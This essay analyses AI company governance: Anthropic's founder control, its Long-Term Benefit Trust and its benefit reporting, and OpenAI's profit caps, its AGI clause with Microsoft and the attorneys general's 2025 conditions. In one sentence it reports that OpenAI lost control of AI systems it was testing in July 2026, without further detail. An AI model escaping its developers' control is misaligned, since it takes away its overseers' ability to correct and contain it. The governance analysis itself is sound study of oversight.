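The founders can lose this control in two ways. If most of them can't agree how to vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so ordinary investors would decide the outcome. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

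Selling or donating stock won't end the founders' control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep control. Owning less stock should reduce their temptation to put profit first, but it also means a bad decision by the founders could cost investors far more than it costs them.

### The trust's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes from the final prospectus that its trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. The trust has five seats, of which four were filled when Anthropic went public:

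- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

Anthropic says in its filing that the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three better than AI safety. The commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

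The trust's power is also indirect. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees can choose directors and give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for even the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

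The trust has not always had the board majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the certificate in force before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, so its appointees made up only half of the six sitting directors. If the board had split between the trust's appointees and those chosen by stockholders, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie.

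The seat was still vacant in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The summary also describes a restriction on one of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat. When the trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee.

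If the committee and the employees both opposed the trust, the trust would freely control only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders, and neither could fill a fourth alone. Anthropic's structure therefore depends on the trust and the staff agreeing, or at least on the company's leaders never forcing a dispute over who controls the board.

### Can investors still override the trust?

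In a 2023 account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's lawyers said that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. But the lawyers didn't publish the percentages, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large investors could reach them.

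Before the listing, the certificate didn't contain the investors' override. loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, and presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed on 22 October 2026.

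A few days later, Mowshowitz read the filing as giving a different group, the founders and employees together, the power to overrule the trust. Coverage of the filing does not make clear whether the older clause also survives in the trust agreement. If it does, and it counts votes the way Anthropic does on general matters, outside investors would find it hard to use. All the Class A stock together has 49.9% of the vote, so no majority could form without the founders. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, all of it nonvoting.

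So investors have probably lost the override in practice, whatever happened to the clause. This weakens Fried and Reiter's argument that investors' power to dismiss Anthropic's guardians protects investors from reckless ones. The founders now have most of that protection, and they need the staff's help to use it.

KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit even if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the trust's share. But as with any PBC, those provisions leave the balancing to the directors.

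### How Anthropic judges its own success

Experts told the Associated Press in November 2026 that these arrangements give Anthropic "wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it's benefiting society" (Ortutay). Sarah Kreps of Cornell worried about an "echo chamber" in Silicon Valley, where people really believe their work is good for humanity. She also wondered whether companies would loosen their models' safeguards to compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything.

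The experts' judgment is right as a matter of law, since a PBC's board picks its own objectives and standards. Anthropic has now shown how it uses that freedom. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides success into five "pillars":

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. AI safety is a universal practice backed by law.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
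5. Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These pillars are clearer than "the long-term benefit of humanity". An outsider could at least look up whether governments have passed safety laws. But the pillars aren't weighted, and they can conflict. Anthropic wants democracies to "hold the lead in AI" under the third pillar, and developers to avoid severe and irreversible harm under the first. If a new model isn't safe enough but a Chinese rival is about to overtake Anthropic, the company can cite the third pillar to justify releasing the model or the first to justify withholding it.

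In the report's foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" and gives examples of progress. Claude helped a team in Burkina Faso spot 25,000 pneumonia cases in clinic registers, and helped security experts find more than 33,000 serious flaws in software. These are real benefits, but readers can't tell from a list of them whether the company does more good than harm.

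Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, more often than Delaware requires, and the trust contributes a closing commentary. This lets the trustees disagree publicly, but it would be more useful if someone outside the company also chose the report's measures.

Anthropic also has a lot of freedom over its charitable spending. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund and allows the company to add another 2% for each 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. At the offering price of $83, the 846.8 million shares in the fund were worth about $70 billion. Anyone can check the 5% figure, but the board decides on each later addition. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and set it up as a company rather than a charity so that it could choose between different forms of giving. That structure probably also keeps the fund outside an attorney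 general's supervision of charities.

### The argument over Anthropic's structure

Anthropic created the trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets a PBC's directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to act on its behalf. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, are supposed to provide that accountability and incentive when a decision has consequences far beyond the company.

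Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press what this kind of structure can prevent. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control the platform, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down. Anthropic's directors are even better protected from a takeover, because an outsider who bought every Class A share on the market couldn't replace them.

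The founders' share makes sense for the same reason. According to KSL, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company over concerns about safety, and a new stockholder has no comparable record. In 2023, the company's lawyers fairly described the trust as a modest experiment.

Critics reply that the structure moves discretion from investors to insiders without making anyone answer for how they use it. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped pick the first ones. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks who will police the trustees. Anthropic's lawyers say the company could sue to enforce the trust, as could stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely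 to sue trustees for letting the company make money dangerously, which is the failure the trust exists to prevent.

Some criticism concerns Anthropic's conduct rather than its structure. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is to have AI help build better AI, and the company tells investors that without this it will lose to its rivals. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has broken its mission, because its leaders can argue that humanity is better off if a careful company builds advanced AI first.

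Mowshowitz has a mixed view of Anthropic overall. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits the company with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice. He also considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### Staff who own shares

The idea of "amoral drift" may help explain how employees behave at both companies. Hart and Zingales used the term for how public companies drop their social commitments under pressure from takeovers and the share price. The Harvard Law Review's chapter applies it to private AI companies, where the pressure comes from "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers with equity.

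The argument is that an AI start-up needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power but doesn't have the cash to pay for them, so it pays partly in equity. That gives staff and suppliers a reason to prefer profitable but riskier choices. They also have far more leverage than ordinary shareholders because they can leave or cut off supplies. Protecting the board against shareholders therefore doesn't protect it from staff and suppliers, who can put more pressure on it.

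OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in 2023. A sale of employees' stock that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Stock worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth roughly $2.8 million. OpenAI's researchers also had less reason than staff normally do to worry about losing their jobs because of a risky strategy, since they could have found new ones within days.

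This fits the facts well, but so do other explanations. Employees may have admired Altman, thought the board had behaved badly by explaining so little, or believed that the mission needed OpenAI to survive. Sutskever helped to remove Altman and then signed the letter, which is hard to explain by money alone, since he owned stock both times. Comparing staff with a lot of equity to staff with little might separate these motives, but the chapter doesn't include such a comparison, and it acknowledges that its account of the crisis is partly speculation. Equity probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much.

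The chapter considers two remedies that involve how these companies pay people. They could award shares that depend on meeting safety goals, as judged by an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. But such awards typically run for three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. The companies could also borrow from investors who accept a low return and whose debt converts to stock if the founders abandon the mission. That would raise cash to pay staff, but few investors may want such debt.

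In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no formal say, but they overruled the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's new structure gives employees a vote on the designated director, and they may side with the founders against the trust. If the theory of amoral drift is right, the company has given a vote to one of the groups most likely to favour profit. But many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worried about AI, and they know far more about the company's models than any trustee does. Now that the stock is public, employees who sell some of it will also have less money at stake in any single decision than OpenAI's staff did.

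Suppliers have no such vote, but they do have contractual rights. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Other agreements govern what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay for its computing equipment. Zinner points out that a supplier with these rights hasn't necessarily used them to pressure Anthropic.

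### Three structures, one result?

If money outweighs governance in this way, companies with very different structures should make similar choices. Maroussia Lévesque concludes that they do in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. The report compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic across the legal forms they have used. It finds that all of them end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", because the rising cost of training and running AI forces them to keep raising money.

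Anthropic is under financial pressure. Lévesque notes that it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Zinner, it has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can cover the first year. Paying the rest depends on growth, which the board would put at risk if it held back a profitable model.

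But the word "any" is too strong. OpenAI's leaders kept the nonprofit in control in 2025, although many investors wanted a more conventional structure. Mowshowitz also notes choices that cost Anthropic money. A company could give way to commercial pressure most of the time and still delay some releases that a rival would have rushed. Comparing companies only by which side won each dispute would miss that difference.

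Three companies are also too few to show that structure makes no difference. They hire from the same pool of researchers, need the same chips and watch each other's launches, so they might behave alike even if their boards had different priorities. A fairer test would include a developer that has similar technology but doesn't need to raise money, and no such company exists.

The similarity also has more than one possible explanation. Stronger guardians might help if investors are the main cause, but if competition is, even guardians with complete control may decide that slowing down alone would only help a less careful rival. Anthropic takes roughly that position in its filing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that the rest of its plan for slowing AI development would have to apply to the whole industry.

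## Did OpenAI's profit cap and AGI clause bind it more firmly than its mission?

OpenAI made two promises that were much more definite than its mission. In 2019 it capped its investors' profits, and in its contracts with Microsoft it agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI. Both terms dealt with who would benefit if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI has since dropped both, while its mission clause still has its 2020 wording.

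### The 2019 cap

When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit subsidiary, it limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and staff signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came before their returns.

The cap was a clear standard, since anyone with the accounts could tell whether an investor had received more than 100 times their money. But a cap has no effect until returns reach it, and an investor who hopes for 20 times their money gives up very little by accepting a limit of 100. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer reminded Elon Musk of his earlier testimony that OpenAI kept to its nonprofit agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, 2026).

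OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and said it expected the multiples to fall. They did at first, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". When Microsoft invested, Fortune (2019) reported that the company had not been part of the first round. Microsoft's cap turned out to be about seven times its investment.

### A limit that grew

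*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes the trial evidence behind that figure. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board listed a "target redemption amount" for the company of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. From 2025, the target would rise with inflation and by another 20% a year until Microsoft had received it all. Ignoring inflation, four 20% rises would bring it to about $191 billion, nearly 15 times Microsoft's investment.

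A limit that rises by 20% a year works more like high-interest debt. Investors are still paid first and their unpaid claim keeps growing, so the nonprofit gets nothing extra unless OpenAI's payouts exceed that growth.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the jury that the increases would come out of the nonprofit's money. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion before everyone reached their cap. The nonprofit's own capped claim within that total was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million value of the intellectual property it had contributed. So the nonprofit would get about 2.2% of the first $275 billion, and Microsoft would get 15 times as much.

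Daily Journal reports that Musk argued the 2023 investment had removed the profit caps. Formally it hadn't, though his view was understandable. Outsiders can use a numerical cap to check a promise only if they know the number, and the terms weren't public, so they could not have settled the question at the time. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, came close with an estimate of about $272 billion for all the caps. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites that estimate.

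### Who could raise the cap?

OpenAI's 2019 rules were meant to keep people with a financial stake out of such decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. That was stricter than Delaware's rule for directors of public benefit corporations.

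However, OpenAI wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". Each cap was a term in an agreement between OpenAI and an investor, so the two could presumably agree to raise it, and the investor would always want to. The directors without financial stakes were supposed to protect the nonprofit, which required them to decide whether a higher cap would serve the mission.

OpenAI's profit cap was precise, but the directors could change it if they judged that the change served the mission, which was the vague language the cap was meant to reinforce. They could easily conclude that raising the cap would serve the mission, because OpenAI's argument about staying ahead of companies with no charitable mission also supports paying investors more.

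### What the nonprofit exchanged

In October 2025, OpenAI ended its profit caps and gave all its owners ordinary stock. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

To compare the cap with the stake that replaced it, suppose all the investors' caps add up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. This example ignores the warrant and any dilution from selling new shares. Let V be the total value that OpenAI's owners have to divide. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until V passes $1 trillion, and then gets V minus $1 trillion. With the stake, it gets 0.26V.

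| Total value (V) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The cap and the stake give the nonprofit the same amount when V − 1 = 0.26V, which makes V about $1.35 trillion. Below that, the nonprofit does better with the stake, which gives it 26 cents of every dollar from the start, while under the cap investors take the whole first trillion. The cap is better at higher values because the nonprofit gets every dollar after the first trillion.

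Whether the nonprofit should prefer the profit cap or the stake depends on how likely OpenAI is to become extremely valuable. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $0.5 trillion or $5 trillion. On average, the cap gives the nonprofit more if the chance of the higher value is above about 5%. A charity might reasonably choose the stake anyway, because a reliable $130 billion would pay for a great deal of medical research. But OpenAI designed the cap for outcomes like the $5 trillion one. In 2019 it expected success to bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone.

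The real break-even point is unclear. Using Schizer's $275 billion instead of the hypothetical $1 trillion, it would be about $372 billion, and OpenAI was already worth about $500 billion at the time of the exchange. That looks bad for the nonprofit but doesn't prove it got too little, because the $500 billion valuation depended on profits that investors expected years later, when the caps would have been higher. If the whole $275 billion had grown by 20% a year, it would have passed $1 trillion in just over seven years. OpenAI also raised much more money after 2023, on terms that Schizer's total doesn't reflect.

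The warrant makes the comparison harder still. Not For Private Gain complained in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders couldn't judge the exchange. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) has since reported that the nonprofit's holdings at the end of 2025 included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant.

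Not For Private Gain also raised concerns about the warrant's effect on decisions. The nonprofit gets more shares only if OpenAI grows very quickly for 15 years, so its directors, who can delay a dangerous model, may be tempted not to. The old cap also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous growth, but the warrant adds a deadline.

### OpenAI's case for the exchange

In a May 2025 letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman called the capped-profit structure "complex". He wrote that it had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services widely available.

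Competition is an odd reason to remove OpenAI's profit caps. If many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn enough to reach the caps, so keeping them should cost investors little. Investors' eagerness to remove them suggests that they thought OpenAI might well reach them. A better version of the argument is that investors who can choose between several AI companies will prefer one that doesn't limit their returns, and that a company whose investors all have different limits is hard to list on a stock exchange.

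Timing was another reason for the change. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", and announced that it would start with $25 billion for curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI. Under the caps, it might have waited many years for that much money. However, the nonprofit has been slow to spend what it has, and made only about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes.

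TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) reports that Coates defended the nonprofit's share at the trial by arguing that, without outside investment, the nonprofit would have owned more of a company worth far less. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI should have stayed a pure charity, but a weaker defence of ending the cap, because Microsoft invested $13 billion while the cap was in place. OpenAI's best evidence for ending the cap is that some later investors made their money conditional on changing the structure, though investors have reason to ask for better terms whether or not they need them.

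### What reaching AGI would have ended

Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI, in 2019, made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that an AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Accounts differ on whether Microsoft would also have lost its rights to earlier models. Either way, a board decision that OpenAI had attained AGI would effectively have ended the partnership, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

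The AGI clause gave the nonprofit a power that few charities with a commercial partner have. If selling AGI seemed bad for humanity, OpenAI could keep it off the market, and Microsoft would have no licence to sell it instead. Not For Private Gain describes the loss of this power as one of the saddest parts of the restructuring.

The board's power to declare AGI had two defects. The public definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter is too loose to settle when AGI has arrived, so the board could have declared it early or late. The clause was supposed to protect humanity, but the board also had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would free OpenAI from an expensive partner. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw the declaration as possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft worried about a premature one.

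### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI and Microsoft addressed the loose definition of AGI by tying it to profits. Under their undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Information reported on the agreement in December 2024, and Willison (2026) quotes the details in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

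A sum of money is easier to check than a comparison between machines and people across the whole economy. But the reported test was whether systems had "the ability to generate" the profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast them. Profit is also a poor measure of what AI can do. A system that could do every job in the world would fail the test if OpenAI sold it at cost, while a less capable chatbot might eventually pass if it was popular and carried enough advertisements.

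The definition suited Microsoft, which would lose access to new technology only once OpenAI could pay it in full. If the definition also followed the caps as they rose by 20% a year, the threshold for AGI would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to technology.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, according to Luciano-Adams. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements. One possible explanation is that a system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI long before it met the contract's, and Microsoft would keep its rights in the meantime.

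### The panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). This was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. However, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and Microsoft didn't explain in its announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would use.

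OpenAI and Microsoft also made much less depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods. That access would end in 2030 even without verification. Analysts at JP Morgan told investors that Microsoft could count on "7 years of runway".

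In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their intellectual property and revenue-sharing terms were unchanged. In a line quoted by Willison, they said the same of the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and it is hard to find anything that a declaration of AGI would still change.

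### Who had to agree

OpenAI's vague mission clause has outlasted the more precise profit cap and AGI clause, but that doesn't mean it was stronger. OpenAI hasn't needed to amend its promise to benefit all of humanity, because a board can reconcile that promise with almost any deal. The board couldn't reconcile the cap with unlimited returns for investors, so OpenAI had to end the cap openly and give the nonprofit something in exchange.

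People could then argue about the price of the profits the nonprofit was giving up. Not For Private Gain notes that in January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which it estimates was between 9% and 19% of the company. The final stake was 26%. Critics could roughly compare each offer with the profits given up, but nobody could have put a price on a change in how the board understood the word "benefits".

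In that sense, the cap did bind OpenAI more firmly than its mission did. OpenAI still removed the cap, because the people with the power to change it either gained from the change or could defend it as good for the mission. Investors would make more money, and management would find it easier to raise capital. The directors approved the terms unanimously, with independent financial advice. The nonprofit would have used profits above the cap for the public's benefit, but the public had no vote. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected on the public's behalf, but they accepted the end of the cap and set conditions on other matters.

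Only OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree to end the AGI clause, and both got something they wanted. Microsoft no longer risks losing revenue because of an AGI declaration, and OpenAI can sell all its products through other cloud companies.

The April 2026 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft limits the total revenue that OpenAI must share with Microsoft. The Information put the limit at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. This new limit will probably last longer than the earlier ones, because Microsoft would surely like to receive more but can't raise it without the consent of OpenAI, which would have to pay.

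The nonprofit should have had the same reason to defend the 2019 cap, since every increase reduced the money it could later receive. But its board also controlled the company that needed the investors' cash. A numerical limit makes a breach visible, but it binds only if the people who would gain from changing it can't. The cap would have needed someone with no stake in OpenAI's next funding round to hold a veto over any increase.

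## What did the attorneys general's 2025 conditions change at OpenAI?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object when OpenAI ended its profit caps in October 2025, and in return the company accepted 20 conditions. Many of these specify a committee, a deadline or a number of days, so they are far easier to check than a promise to benefit humanity. The first year under the conditions was difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI systems it was testing, and in November California sued.

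### What the two offices obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for the review and worked with its counterpart in California. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a year and a half of investigation and negotiation and said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

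The 2025 conditions protect OpenAI's mission more than its December 2024 plan would have, but less than the structure it adopted in 2019. Under the 2019 structure, the mission came before profit in every decision. Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded charitable work in health care, education and science. Under the conditions, the nonprofit chooses the directors of OpenAI Group, the new PBC, but the mission comes first only on safety and security. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called this a "substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

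The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which overlap almost completely. California also obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters there. Compliance is easy to check, but the promise is "subject to" the ability of the nonprofit's board "to advance the mission". OpenAI could therefore give notice and leave if the directors decided that its mission of benefiting humanity required it.

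### The rule on "safety and security issues"

The conditions require OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit. Anyone can compare the two texts, and the requirement stops the company from quietly adopting an easier mission, but it doesn't make the mission any less vague.

A more important rule requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". On everything else they can balance interests, as the directors of any PBC can, so someone has to decide which issues count as safety and security. The memorandum doesn't define the term, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained its interpretation.

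The memorandum's closest thing to a definition of safety and security is circular. It treats every decision of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee as a safety and security matter, and gives that committee power over company actions "relating to safety and security".

Cutting two weeks of safety tests to meet a launch date would surely count as a safety matter. Selling models to the armed forces might count too, or it might be an ordinary sale, and lobbying against a safety law might just be politics. Not For Private Gain said in 2025 that the rule should have explicitly covered lobbying, and in September 2026 it asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. Directors may weigh the revenue from such a contract if the board treats it as commercial, but not if the board treats it as a safety matter.

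Even where the rule plainly applies, it restricts directors' reasons rather than their actions. A director who wants to release a risky model because investors are impatient can instead cite OpenAI's usual argument about staying ahead of less careful rivals, which is an argument about the mission. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need emails or minutes that revealed the real reason. But the rule does protect directors who turn down a profitable launch, because stockholders can hardly complain that the board ignored interests it had to ignore.

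### The committee that can halt a release

The agreement's clearest safety power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions, in line with earlier practice. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in more detail. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has published neither document, so outsiders can't tell exactly which actions the committee can refuse.

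The best evidence of how the committee works comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

Kolter's sworn testimony suggests that the committee's power to halt releases has a practical effect. But outsiders don't know which models he meant, when or why the committee asked for the delays, or how long they lasted. The committee could already halt releases before October 2025, so the two requests may have had nothing to do with the attorneys general.

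Kolter doesn't sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. These rights make it hard for the directors to withhold information from him. They don't help if managers withhold information from the directors, as Helen Toner said happened to the old board before ChatGPT's launch.

The committee's members are also part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits poorly with an arrangement in which the nonprofit is supposed to have the final say on safety.

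*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, treats proper staffing of the committee as a requirement. The memorandum requires only that OpenAI Group supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so its directors already have the power to get the committee more staff if it is short.

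### Two boards with nine directors in common

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find one more director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the "bare minimum", which is accurate in number, since OpenAI added only the one director required. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

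This overlap weakens the nonprofit's most important powers. The nonprofit alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company and several other steps. Nine of the 11 people voting for the nonprofit would be judging themselves, or a proposal they had probably already supported as company directors. Kolter and Christiano could object, but they would lose nine to two if the others voted together.

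To reduce the conflict, the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. This might help a director who is confused about those duties, but it will do less for one who understands them and is under pressure to raise money.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent. Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets the employment part of the independence test. The other part excludes anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but OpenAI Group's board decides whether its own members meet that standard.

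Critics doubt that the rule on director independence is strict enough. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general. None of this proves that a director put private interests first. But OpenAI hasn't said which directors it counts as independent or what standard it uses, so outsiders can't check its judgment.

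Stockholders can also remove OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. If the nonprofit kept its original 26% stake and each share had one vote, removing a director it wanted to keep would take the votes of about 90% of the other shares, which is unlikely. If sales of new stock cut the nonprofit's stake to 20%, the figure would drop to about 83%.

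### What regulators learn and what they can do

California gets 21 days' notice of a change in OpenAI Group's mission or a change of control. The state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed. However, the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, only three weeks to decide whether to go to court. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of nothing that would have required a notice.

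OpenAI Group's senior executives must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office "timely information" about its operations and its progress towards the mission. Nothing public shows how often these meetings happen or what they cover. The state can easily check the meeting dates, but it and OpenAI could easily disagree about what counts as "timely".

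The annual public report on the mission ought to be the most useful condition for everyone else. OpenAI hadn't published one by early September 2026, when the first was almost due, and it isn't clear whether one has appeared since. The memorandum doesn't set a date for the report or specify what it must measure.

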